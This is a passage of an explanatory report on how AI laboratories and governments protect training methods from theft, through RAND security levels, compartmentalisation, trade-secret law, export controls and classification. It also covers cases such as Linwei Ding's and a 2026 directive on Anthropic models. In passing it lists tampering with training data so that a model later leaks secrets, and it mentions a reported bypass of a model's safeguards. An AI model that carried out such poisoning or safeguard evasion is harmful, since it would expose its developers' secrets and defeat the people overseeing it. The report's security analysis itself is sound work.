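| 3 | Ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, staff screening, no personal devices for research | Noticeable |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Separate encryption for each compartment, two-person access, travel rules | Changes how the company works |
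| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion, with a leading state's resources | Isolated facilities, government-style vetting, no remote work | Severe |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 also needs everything in levels 1 to 3, and it needs suitable protection for its weights. RAND thinks many companies may already have the measures in levels 1 and 2, and that an ordinary business could reach level 3. At level 5, staff might have to live on site, and only people cleared by a single country's government could see the most sensitive methods. Even then, RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

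Level 4 can be reasonable for a commercial secret because an attack of that size costs little compared with what a method can be worth. If stealing one method saves a rival $500 million a year, as in the earlier example, that is nearly $10 million a week. A $10 million operation would therefore pay for itself if it gave the rival a working method about a week sooner. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations of this size a year.

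The higher levels also take years to prepare, because a company has to build secure facilities and vet its staff. A method may stay valuable for only weeks or months. If a company waits until it has a secret worth guarding at level 5, the secret will probably lose its value before the company is ready to protect it. The company therefore has to decide whether to prepare before it knows what it will be guarding.

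### How methods get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways a method could leak, in nine categories. Four concern ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, spying through people, surveillance and network access, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers.

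RAND took 38 of the attack routes from its work on model weights and added six for methods. Five of the six do not require the attacker to copy a file: watching or listening from outside a building, doing the same from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing a secret out of an employee in conversation, and learning it from a former employee. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Surveillance may capture a diagram on a whiteboard even when it could never capture a file of model weights. RAND cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which hired testers obtained sensitive information in 91% of attempts just by looking around.

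The workshop participants consistently ranked spying through people as the most serious threat. AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer considers secret. A spy can make a question sound like ordinary professional interest. Former employees take what they know with them, sometimes without realising that it is secret. Three of the 20 participants specialised in this kind of spying, which may have raised its ranking a little, but the security engineers and other specialists also considered it a primary risk.

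The framework does not fully reflect this ranking. The experts thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees or deceive current ones. But RAND puts insiders in the third class of attacker, so staff screening and monitoring for unusual behaviour begin only at level 3. Levels 1 and 2 rely on confidentiality agreements, training and a proper procedure for when someone leaves.

The experts agreed about levels 1 and 2, and about the need for compartmentalisation. They disagreed about costly physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Those from traditional cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered it essential against a foreign state. The experts also argued about measures that slow research or damage a company's culture. Both sides accepted that the threat was real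 and that strict security was expensive. They differed on whether a particular company's methods were valuable enough to justify the disruption, which a workshop of security specialists was not well placed to settle.

### Dividing the secrets

A company that wants to compartmentalise its methods must first decide where to draw the boundaries. RAND suggests, for example, separating network designs from data processing, research prototypes from finished systems, or current methods from future plans. The company then decides who may see each part and how information may pass between parts.

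RAND's example is an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of compute. A researcher on the data team wants to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of text, because her team is deciding what data to prioritise next. What happens when she asks depends on the security level:

- With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.
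- At level 1, the company's systems are secure against outsiders, but she can open the training team's files and read the recipe, as any employee can.
- At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary of how the data affects the results.
- At level 3, each team's secrets have a codeword and a list of authorised people. Someone on the training team's list writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer and checks it for unusual patterns.
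- At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. Her copy carries a mark that identifies her if it leaks, and each team's files have separate encryption keys.
- At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who cannot see technical material, a security officer reviews the answer, and staff carry it between buildings on a storage device.

Up to level 4, one person can have access to two compartments if the job requires it. At level 5, nobody with access to one of the most sensitive compartments may have access to another, and anyone who transfers between them needs a formal review and perhaps a waiting period. A spy who recruits an employee therefore gets the contents of only one of these compartments, and must recruit someone else to get another.

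The same divisions make research harder, because they give a laboratory's own staff a milder version of the problem a thief has with an incomplete recipe. The data researcher gets an answer to her question but may not learn something important that she didn't know to ask about, and the training team may not know that it matters. Collins's laser builders passed on instructions without knowing which details mattered, and colleagues who write summaries for each other could easily do the same.

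Compartmentalization also reduces the number of combinations that researchers can try. If a laboratory has 20 methods, there are 190 possible pairs, and a researcher who knows all 20 methods could think of any of them. If the laboratory divides the methods into four compartments of five, each compartment contains only ten pairs, for a total of 40. The other 150 pairs, 79% of the total, combine methods from different compartments. Most pairs are probably not worth testing, but someone has to know both methods to judge that. Laboratories also need to test methods together because the gains from different methods overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

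Software can do some of the combining. One of RAND's level 3 measures is to have computers assemble the secret parts of a system only when a job runs, and remove the assembled copy afterwards. A training run could then use methods from every compartment without any researcher having seen them all. Failed runs would still be hard to diagnose. Hugging Face's staff solved one problem quickly because they remembered an old bug, but in a divided laboratory the person who recognises a symptom may not be allowed to see the cause.

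Delaying an improvement costs money even when nothing fails. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that in some weeks Anthropic implements something like a 20% improvement in the efficiency of running its models. If an approval process held up such an improvement for a week, the company would waste about a sixth of what it spends on running its models that week.

### A sentence and a pipeline

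RAND sets its security levels for a whole organisation, but the measures that best protect a method that can be stated in a sentence differ from those that best protect a large training pipeline.

The Chinchilla rule about model size and training data fits in a sentence, so encrypting the document that contains it does not stop a researcher from repeating it. To keep such a rule secret, a laboratory would also have to hide the sizes of its models and datasets, since anyone who knew these figures for two or three training runs could work out the rule.

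The most useful protection is to tell fewer people. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people leaks it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The 1% is only an assumption, but it shows how much the number of people with access matters. With 1,000 people, the number Dean assumed had broad access to a laboratory's secrets, a leak within a year is almost certain. With 50 people the chance is 39%, and with ten it is about 10%. Even with 50 people, a leak within two years is more likely than not, so limiting access to a few people is most useful for secrets that will lose their value within a year or so.

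A pipeline of 50,000 lines of code is too long to memorise or explain in conversation, but it makes a small file. At 40 characters a line, it takes up about two megabytes, a millionth of the two terabytes that Dean estimated for a leading model's weights. On a one-gigabit connection, the weights would take more than four hours to send and the pipeline less than a fiftieth of a second. Alarms that look for very large transfers would miss the pipeline, so the company needs software that recognises sensitive files by their labels, whatever their size, and blocks them from leaving.

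| Measure | Method that fits in a sentence | Large training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Telling fewer people | Helps most | Helps |
| Training staff to be careful in conversation | Helps a lot | Helps a little, since talk conveys only fragments |
| Reviewing papers and talks | Helps a lot | Protects the main ideas |
| Separate encryption and access lists | Protects only the documents | Helps most |
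| Blocking uploads and removable drives | Helps a little | Helps a lot |
| Marking each person's copy | Fails if the person retells the idea | Helps trace a leak |

RAND also suggests giving different people slightly different versions of a recipe, so that a leaked version identifies its source. This could work for a one-sentence recipe if the sentence contains a number that can be altered. But if someone used the altered number in an experiment, the company could waste compute or draw the wrong conclusion about the method.

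A pipeline can also leak through AI assistants. RAND recommends that companies control the use of secret methods as training data from level 2, and ban coding assistants that send data to outside suppliers at level 4. The ban would have little effect on a frontier laboratory that could run its own assistant on its own computers. A smaller company would have to give up its best tools or run a weaker model itself.

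### What laboratories do

OpenAI has used a form of compartmentalisation, which it calls "information tenting", since at least 2024. The Financial Times learned about the restrictions from several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that while OpenAI was developing o1 under the codename Strawberry, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

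OpenAI's restrictions cover methods as well as weights. Futurism reported that they limit who can see or discuss algorithms and new products. OpenAI also keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying* describes as a measure to protect weights. OpenAI's codenames and lists of cleared staff resemble measures in RAND's level 3, and its fingerprint scanners resemble those in level 4. But meeting a level takes more than a few of its measures, and the reports do not describe enough of OpenAI's security to show which level it meets.

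City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reported that the tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing". A single large tent divides secrets crudely, because an insider who gets in can see everything, while a colleague outside cannot get even a summary. OpenAI has since refined the system, according to Maginative.

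It's hard to tell how much the secrecy around o1 achieved, because DeepSeek already had its main algorithm and o1's release showed everyone that the approach worked. Secrecy could have protected the idea only until the release. After that it could still protect the details, which DeepSeek had to work out for itself or find elsewhere.

Google DeepMind has restricted publication, which protects its methods but not its model weights. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had introduced a stricter review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that the stricter review applies to papers that might interest competitors, and that researchers could not publish some papers at all, including some with sensitive information about the Gemini models.

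The change matters because Google's researchers published both the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. One current researcher told the Financial Times it was hard to imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. But Google also has reasons to withhold research besides protecting methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company held back work that made its own models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's.

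Limits on publication may also push researchers to leave. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) reports figures from Zeki, which tracks where researchers move. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers thought the publication rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing is consistent with that, but rivals were also offering very high pay at the time. If the rules did contribute, they may have kept some methods out of DeepMind's papers while leading people who knew those methods to join three of its closest competitors.

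Anthropic's published commitments deal mainly with dangerous models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in 2023, and the company released a third version in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of security and safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". It also publishes risk reports. The first, *Risk Report*, has a section on security controls, but its purpose is to assess whether the company's AI systems could cause a catastrophe.

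In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the policy as requiring protection against insiders. He says it also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, citing RAND's level 4. RAND had not yet published its levels for methods when the policy came out, so the recommendation must refer to the levels for weights. Stricter controls on insiders would protect methods too, but a company could reach level 4 for weights and still let every researcher read every recipe. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

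Anthropic removed parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) from the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company can read the complete version. Sharing it this widely makes a leak more likely, but lets staff check whether the company is keeping its promises. Staff could not do this at a company that shared all such information only on a need-to-know basis.

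Laboratories also try to limit what customers can learn from their products. Amodei told ChinaTalk that some companies hide their models' reasoning partly because distillation is hard to prevent. He hoped someone would develop a statistical test for whether one model was distilled from another, since distilled models tend to pick up the original's mannerisms. But he said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods for making AI systems more reliable. A laboratory that shares such methods but guards the ones that make models more capable has to decide which kind each new method is, and a method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful.

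## Legal controls on people, publication and exports

A laboratory's internal rules have little force over someone who has left, and none over a rival. At that point the owner of a method depends on the law. The main legal instruments differ in how much they cover:

| Instrument | Recipes | Know-how | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Yes | Only what the owner can describe | Rivals may find the method themselves |
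| Non-compete clauses | Yes, while the clause lasts | Yes, while the clause lasts | Mostly void in California |
| US export controls | Unpublished ones, if the government controls them | What people explain or demonstrate, on the same condition | No general control on AI training methods |
| US classification | Yes | Partly, by limiting who does the work | Rarely applies to private research |
| Chinese travel limits | Yes | Yes | People can still publish or send messages |

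### Trade secrets

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk write that AI companies treat code, network designs, training data and optimisation methods as trade secrets. The measures the lawyers recommend, such as limiting access and recovering devices when someone leaves, resemble those in RAND's lower security levels.

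An employee who memorises a secret recipe and recites it to a new employer can break the law, just like one who copies a file. But a rival may lawfully discover the same method independently, or work it out by studying a product it obtained honestly.

An owner who sues over a trade secret must say exactly what the secret is. In January 2026 APT, which makes analytics software for retailers, lost in a federal appeals court to MarketDial, a competitor. APT alleged that two consultants had seen its materials before founding MarketDial. Farella Braun + Martel's *Why Distinguishing Trade Secrets From Public Knowledge Matters* explains that APT had pointed to a deployment guide, a briefing and its customised data feeds without identifying which algorithms, settings or workflows in them were secret. The court didn't think it should have to search hundreds of pages to find out. Californian courts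 generally expect this precision from the start of a case.

Before DeepSeek published GRPO, a company could easily have identified a one-line formula like it to a judge. Know-how is harder to identify, because a company can't describe what its researchers have never put into words. Farella Braun + Martel, a law firm, advises companies to document their workflows and models. That would bring more know-how under legal protection, but the documents could be stolen, as could Ankura's log of failed ideas.

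The law usually leaves workers free to use their general skill and experience. An engineer who has learned to recognise a failing training run can use that ability in her next job, although she can't take her old employer's logs. The 2016 act also prevents a court from blocking a new job merely because of what a person knows. The former employer needs evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret.

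### The Linwei Ding case

In the best-known criminal case, the secrets were mostly engineering that Google had already written down. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year, starting in May 2022. The jury found that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). The pages covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

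While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company mentioned experience with Google's platform and wrote that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding may have believed this or may have wanted others to. The trial did not test the claim, because prosecutors had to prove theft, not that anyone could build the platform from the files.

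In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires knowing or intending that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, when he copied the files, that China's government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

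The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, although the standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him in October.

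About 44 months passed between Ding's first upload and the verdict. Many algorithmic secrets would have lost their value by then, so prosecution works mainly by deterring other employees. It probably deters foreign intelligence services much less, because American courts usually cannot reach their officers.

### xAI's suits

Holding a competitor responsible proved harder for Elon Musk's company xAI. It sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The suit against OpenAI alleged that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI.

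Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. In a ruling quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced theft or that the recruits used stolen secrets in their new jobs. On 15 June she dismissed the revised version permanently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li.

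The two cases suggest that trade-secret law works better against copying files than against talking. Prosecutors could show which files Ding had uploaded. But when a former employee explains a method to new colleagues, the old employer may never learn what was said, and the new employer will hold most of the evidence.

### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set period. The employer doesn't have to identify a secret or prove that anyone disclosed it, so the clause covers even skills that nobody can describe.

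California has long made almost all non-compete clauses void, except when someone sells a business. Since 2024 this has applied even to clauses that employees signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-compete clauses nationwide in 2024, but a judge in Texas blocked the ban, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

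British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it is no broader than the employer reasonably needs to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses lasting up to a year for some staff in Britain and paid them during that period.

Such a wait can protect a recipe until rivals discover it themselves, but it only delays the loss of know-how. Suppose a researcher knows a secret method that rivals would discover within eight months, and she has to wait 12 months before joining one of them. By the time she joined, they would already have the method, but her ability to diagnose a failing training run would probably have lost little of its value.

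Economists have used changes in state law to study how noncompete clauses affect innovation. Michigan made these clauses enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an older law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that inventors in the state changed employers less often after the repeal. The effect was strongest for inventors whose skills were specific to their company or to a narrow technical field. These are probably the kind of people a frontier laboratory would most want to keep.

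A 2023 paper by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei examined changes in noncompete law across the United States between 1991 and 2014. It found that an average-sized increase in the enforceability of noncompete agreements reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, because laboratories keep many of their best methods secret. The paper also measures the effect on innovation overall, and a single laboratory could gain from a noncompete clause that slowed everyone else.

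A government that wants to stay ahead of foreign rivals might prefer to let researchers move between domestic laboratories, since this spreads good methods. But each move increases the number of people who know a secret and could leak it abroad.

### Export controls on technology

US export rules cover information as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), have long applied to source code and unpublished technical data (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Emailing controlled technology to a customer abroad counts as an export.

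If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations also treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a release has to reveal the technology, so a brief look at an item may not count. A conversation or demonstration can count, so the rule can cover know-how that one colleague passes to another.

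The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. Ding became a permanent resident in 2021, the year before he started copying files, so the rule did not restrict what Google could show him.

The regulations exclude two kinds of information that matter for AI: published information, which the public can obtain without restriction, and fundamental research, whose results researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A university group that intends to publish its work can usually discuss it with foreign students without a licence. A secret method at a frontier laboratory qualifies for neither exclusion, but the company could remove it from the regulations by publishing it, so export controls do not force companies to keep their methods secret.

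A company needs a licence only if the government controls the technology for the intended destination or use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the regulations define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use another item. The control list includes advanced chips and technology for making them, but it has no general entry for AI training methods.

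BIS could add one. Mayer Brown, a law firm, suggests that BIS could set public thresholds for AI models through a holding category for items that are not yet on the main list. BIS used this category in 2020 for a narrow type of AI software that analyses satellite images. A public control on a secret training method would be awkward, though, because BIS would have to describe the method well enough for companies to recognise it. Rivals would learn from the description which method the US government considered valuable.

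A private letter to one company avoids giving away the method, but outsiders cannot comment on the rule or check its scope. Hoefer warns that a series of such decisions can gradually become a policy that nobody has set out as a whole.

The United States has also restricted how people can use their skills. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at certain factories in China, even if no American technology is involved. A similar rule for AI could stop American researchers from working for Chinese laboratories without anyone having to identify a secret they might disclose.

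### The control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights to the control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The control covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless anyone could download them. It would have required licences to send the most advanced American models to many countries. The new entry covered only the weights, so a company could still have explained its training methods to a foreign colleague.

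The control never had much practical effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed it and removed the entry for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips used in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that supplying computing power was a service outside its regulations. The rule does not protect any recipe, but a Chinese laboratory that steals one still needs chips, and the rule makes it harder to rent them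 abroad.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the department's letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models to a foreign person. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

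The government's reasons are disputed. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws. Hoefer cites a single-source report that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern with the company.

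The Commerce Department relaxed the order on 26 June. It let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 and exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

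The directive lasted 18 days and covered two finished models. It didn't mention training methods, but it kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, which may have slowed any research that relied on the model.

Lawyers questioned whether access to a model is an export. Mayer Brown points to three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside the export rules. One possible reply is that access amounts to a release because a user can distil the model. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. An Anthropic customer sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

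A deemed-export control on methods would face less of this difficulty, because explaining a method does reveal it. But the control could badly disrupt a laboratory. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied in China are probably now US citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule exempts. The laboratory would need licences for the others or have to exclude them from discussions with colleagues.

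### Classification

Classification restricts information to people whom the government has cleared. It can cover know-how as well as documents, because it also limits who may do the work and what they may say about it. But under the current executive order, issued in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. This normally excludes a method that a company develops with its own money and staff. The government could classify such work more easily if it paid the company to do it under a contract.

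Nuclear weapons have stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to mark it as secret first. The government reads the restriction as covering even an idea that a private citizen has just had. A nuclear weapon design that an AI model produced could fall under this definition, but a general method for training the model would not.

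The government tested its power over private writers in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. A federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication that March. He accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a hydrogen bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by providing "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

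Warren was worried about the same kind of help that a rival AI laboratory would get from a list of failed experiments. His order did not keep the information secret for long. Other people worked out similar details, a newspaper printed a letter describing them that September, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government can restrict private ideas in this way, so a similar order for AI would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

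President Reagan's 1985 National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) directs that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification if national security requires control. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, so it does not protect a company's secret methods from new controls.

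The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on patent applications, including those for private inventions, if disclosure would harm national security. A laboratory can avoid this by not applying for a patent, and one that wants to keep a method secret would not apply anyway because patents are public.

Congress would need to pass a new law to put private AI methods under rules like those for nuclear weapons, and the law would have to define which methods it covered. That definition would be hard to write because the same training method can improve both a customer-service program and a tool for cyberattacks.

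### Chinese limits on travel

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US government might detain executives as leverage in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports. Both accounts come from the press, and no published Chinese rule sets out who is covered.

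A travel limit controls know-how directly because a researcher who stays at home cannot join a foreign laboratory or help it debug a training run. It also makes casual disclosures at foreign conferences less likely. The researcher can still send messages or publish papers, and DeepSeek has continued to publish its methods in detail. The authorities could be restricting travel but not publication because they think experienced staff are worth more than written recipes. They could also mainly fear that researchers will be arrested or recruited abroad, so the policy is weak evidence of what they believe about know-how.

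Travel limits also stop researchers from learning from people abroad, and they may persuade some to leave before the limits apply to them. The United States used such a limit in 1950, when it prevented Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, from returning to China, apparently in part so that his knowledge of American weapons would go out of date. It let him leave in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

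## How far to restrict information

Whether a method is worth restricting depends largely on how much time a leak would save a rival. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this and makes it easier to compare cases.

Suppose a laboratory gets a new method working at month 0. A rival without help would discover the same method after D months and need another U months to make it work, so it would succeed at month D + U. If the method leaks at month L and the rival needs C months to make the copied idea work, it succeeds at month L + C. The number of months the rival gains from the leak is

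(D + U) − (L + C)

| What leaks | D | U | L | C | Gain in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small trick | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A document describing a complex method | 10 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| The same document, and the rival hires experienced staff | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The complex method takes nine months to copy from a document but only three to implement after discovering it, because a team that spends ten months discovering a method learns much of what it needs along the way. With the document, the rival still succeeds in month 10 instead of month 13, a gain of three months. If the document were a complete recipe that the rival could use within a month, the gain would be 11 months. The need for know-how therefore cuts the gain by eight months. Hiring experienced staff recovers five of those eight.

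Suppose the complex method halves the compute a rival needs and the rival spends $1 billion a year on training, as in the earlier example. Each month is then worth about $42 million. The document alone is worth $125 million and the document with the staff about $333 million, so the rival could pay the recruits up to $208 million for this one method without losing money. That would cover two of the $100 million pay packages Collison mentioned.

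How long a method stays useful limits all these gains. If something better replaces the complex method at month 11, the rival gains only one month from the document, or six from the document and the staff together. Even temporary security helps, because each month of delay before a leak takes a month off the gain. If the leak comes at month 4 instead of month 1, the rival gains nothing from the small trick or from the document alone, but still gains five months if it also hires staff.

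D is the hardest number to estimate. Nobody published a correction to OpenAI's scaling rule for years, but DeepSeek took only months to follow o1. A laboratory cannot easily tell which case a new discovery will resemble. People who disagree about secrecy often disagree about D, or about which rivals matter.

### Secrecy on a military scale

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes that laboratories guard their methods as closely as military secrets. Research staff would work in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified material, with security clearances, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. Laboratories would start with the ordinary precautions of a secretive trading firm and tighten them as Chinese espionage grows. He thinks the strictest measures need the US government's help, partly because companies cannot threaten people with prison for leaking.

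Limiting employees' freedom to leave may be the most important of these measures for protecting complex methods, because experienced staff can save a rival a lot of time. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

He accepts that security would slow research, but argues that the United States is better off keeping an advantage from research at 90% of full speed than keeping none because rivals steal everything at once. Whether he is right depends on how fast the rival could go without stealing. Suppose an American laboratory and a rival start level, and theft lets the rival use every American method three months after its invention. With no security, the American laboratory is three months ahead after two years. With perfect security and a 10% slowdown, it makes 21.6 months of progress in that time. The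 size of its lead then depends on the rival's own research:

| Rival's research speed without theft | Rival's progress in two years | American lead with perfect security |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the American laboratory's full speed | 12 months | 9.6 months |
| 70% | 16.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 80% | 19.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 90% | 21.6 months | None |

Security increases the lead only if the rival's own speed is below about 78%. Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, which implies a much slower rival. But in March 2025 Amodei said at CFR that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If those innovations were mostly DeepSeek's own work, strict secrecy would gain the United States less than Aschenbrenner hoped. The 10% slowdown is also Aschenbrenner's example rather than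 a measurement, and no real security is perfect.

Aschenbrenner's other reason for secrecy is safety. He argues that a lead of one to two years, unlike a lead of one or two months, would give the United States time to make very capable systems safe, perhaps by spending an extra six months on research into controlling them. This assumes that the companies in the lead would use the time for that research. Several competing American companies share the lead over China, and one that paused for six months could fall behind the others. Secrecy would therefore provide time for safety work only if the companies agreed to slow down together or the government made them.

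He also predicted in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but the prediction is hard to check because a successful theft might never become public.

### The graphite measurement

Aschenbrenner's historical example shows how much a single secret fact can matter. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. His result suggested that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Another physicist, Leo Szilard, urged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but eventually agreed.

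In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, so the German project turned to heavy water instead. Because Fermi had not published, the Germans had no figure to check theirs against. The German project also had far less money and industry behind it than the American one, so Aschenbrenner probably overstates the mistake's importance in believing that it ultimately doomed the German effort.

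The example does show that competent scientists can fail to rediscover a simple fact. Fermi's result was a number that anyone could have passed on in a sentence, and no know-how protected it. But the secret lasted because Bothe made an error, and the Americans could not have planned on that. If Bothe had measured correctly, the Germans would have had the answer only months after Fermi.

### Keeping dangerous methods unpublished

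Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are also interested in secrecy, but for a very different purpose. They work at MIRI and think the current course of AI development is likely to end in human extinction. They oppose the race that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win, and want countries to jointly build the means to halt the most advanced AI work.

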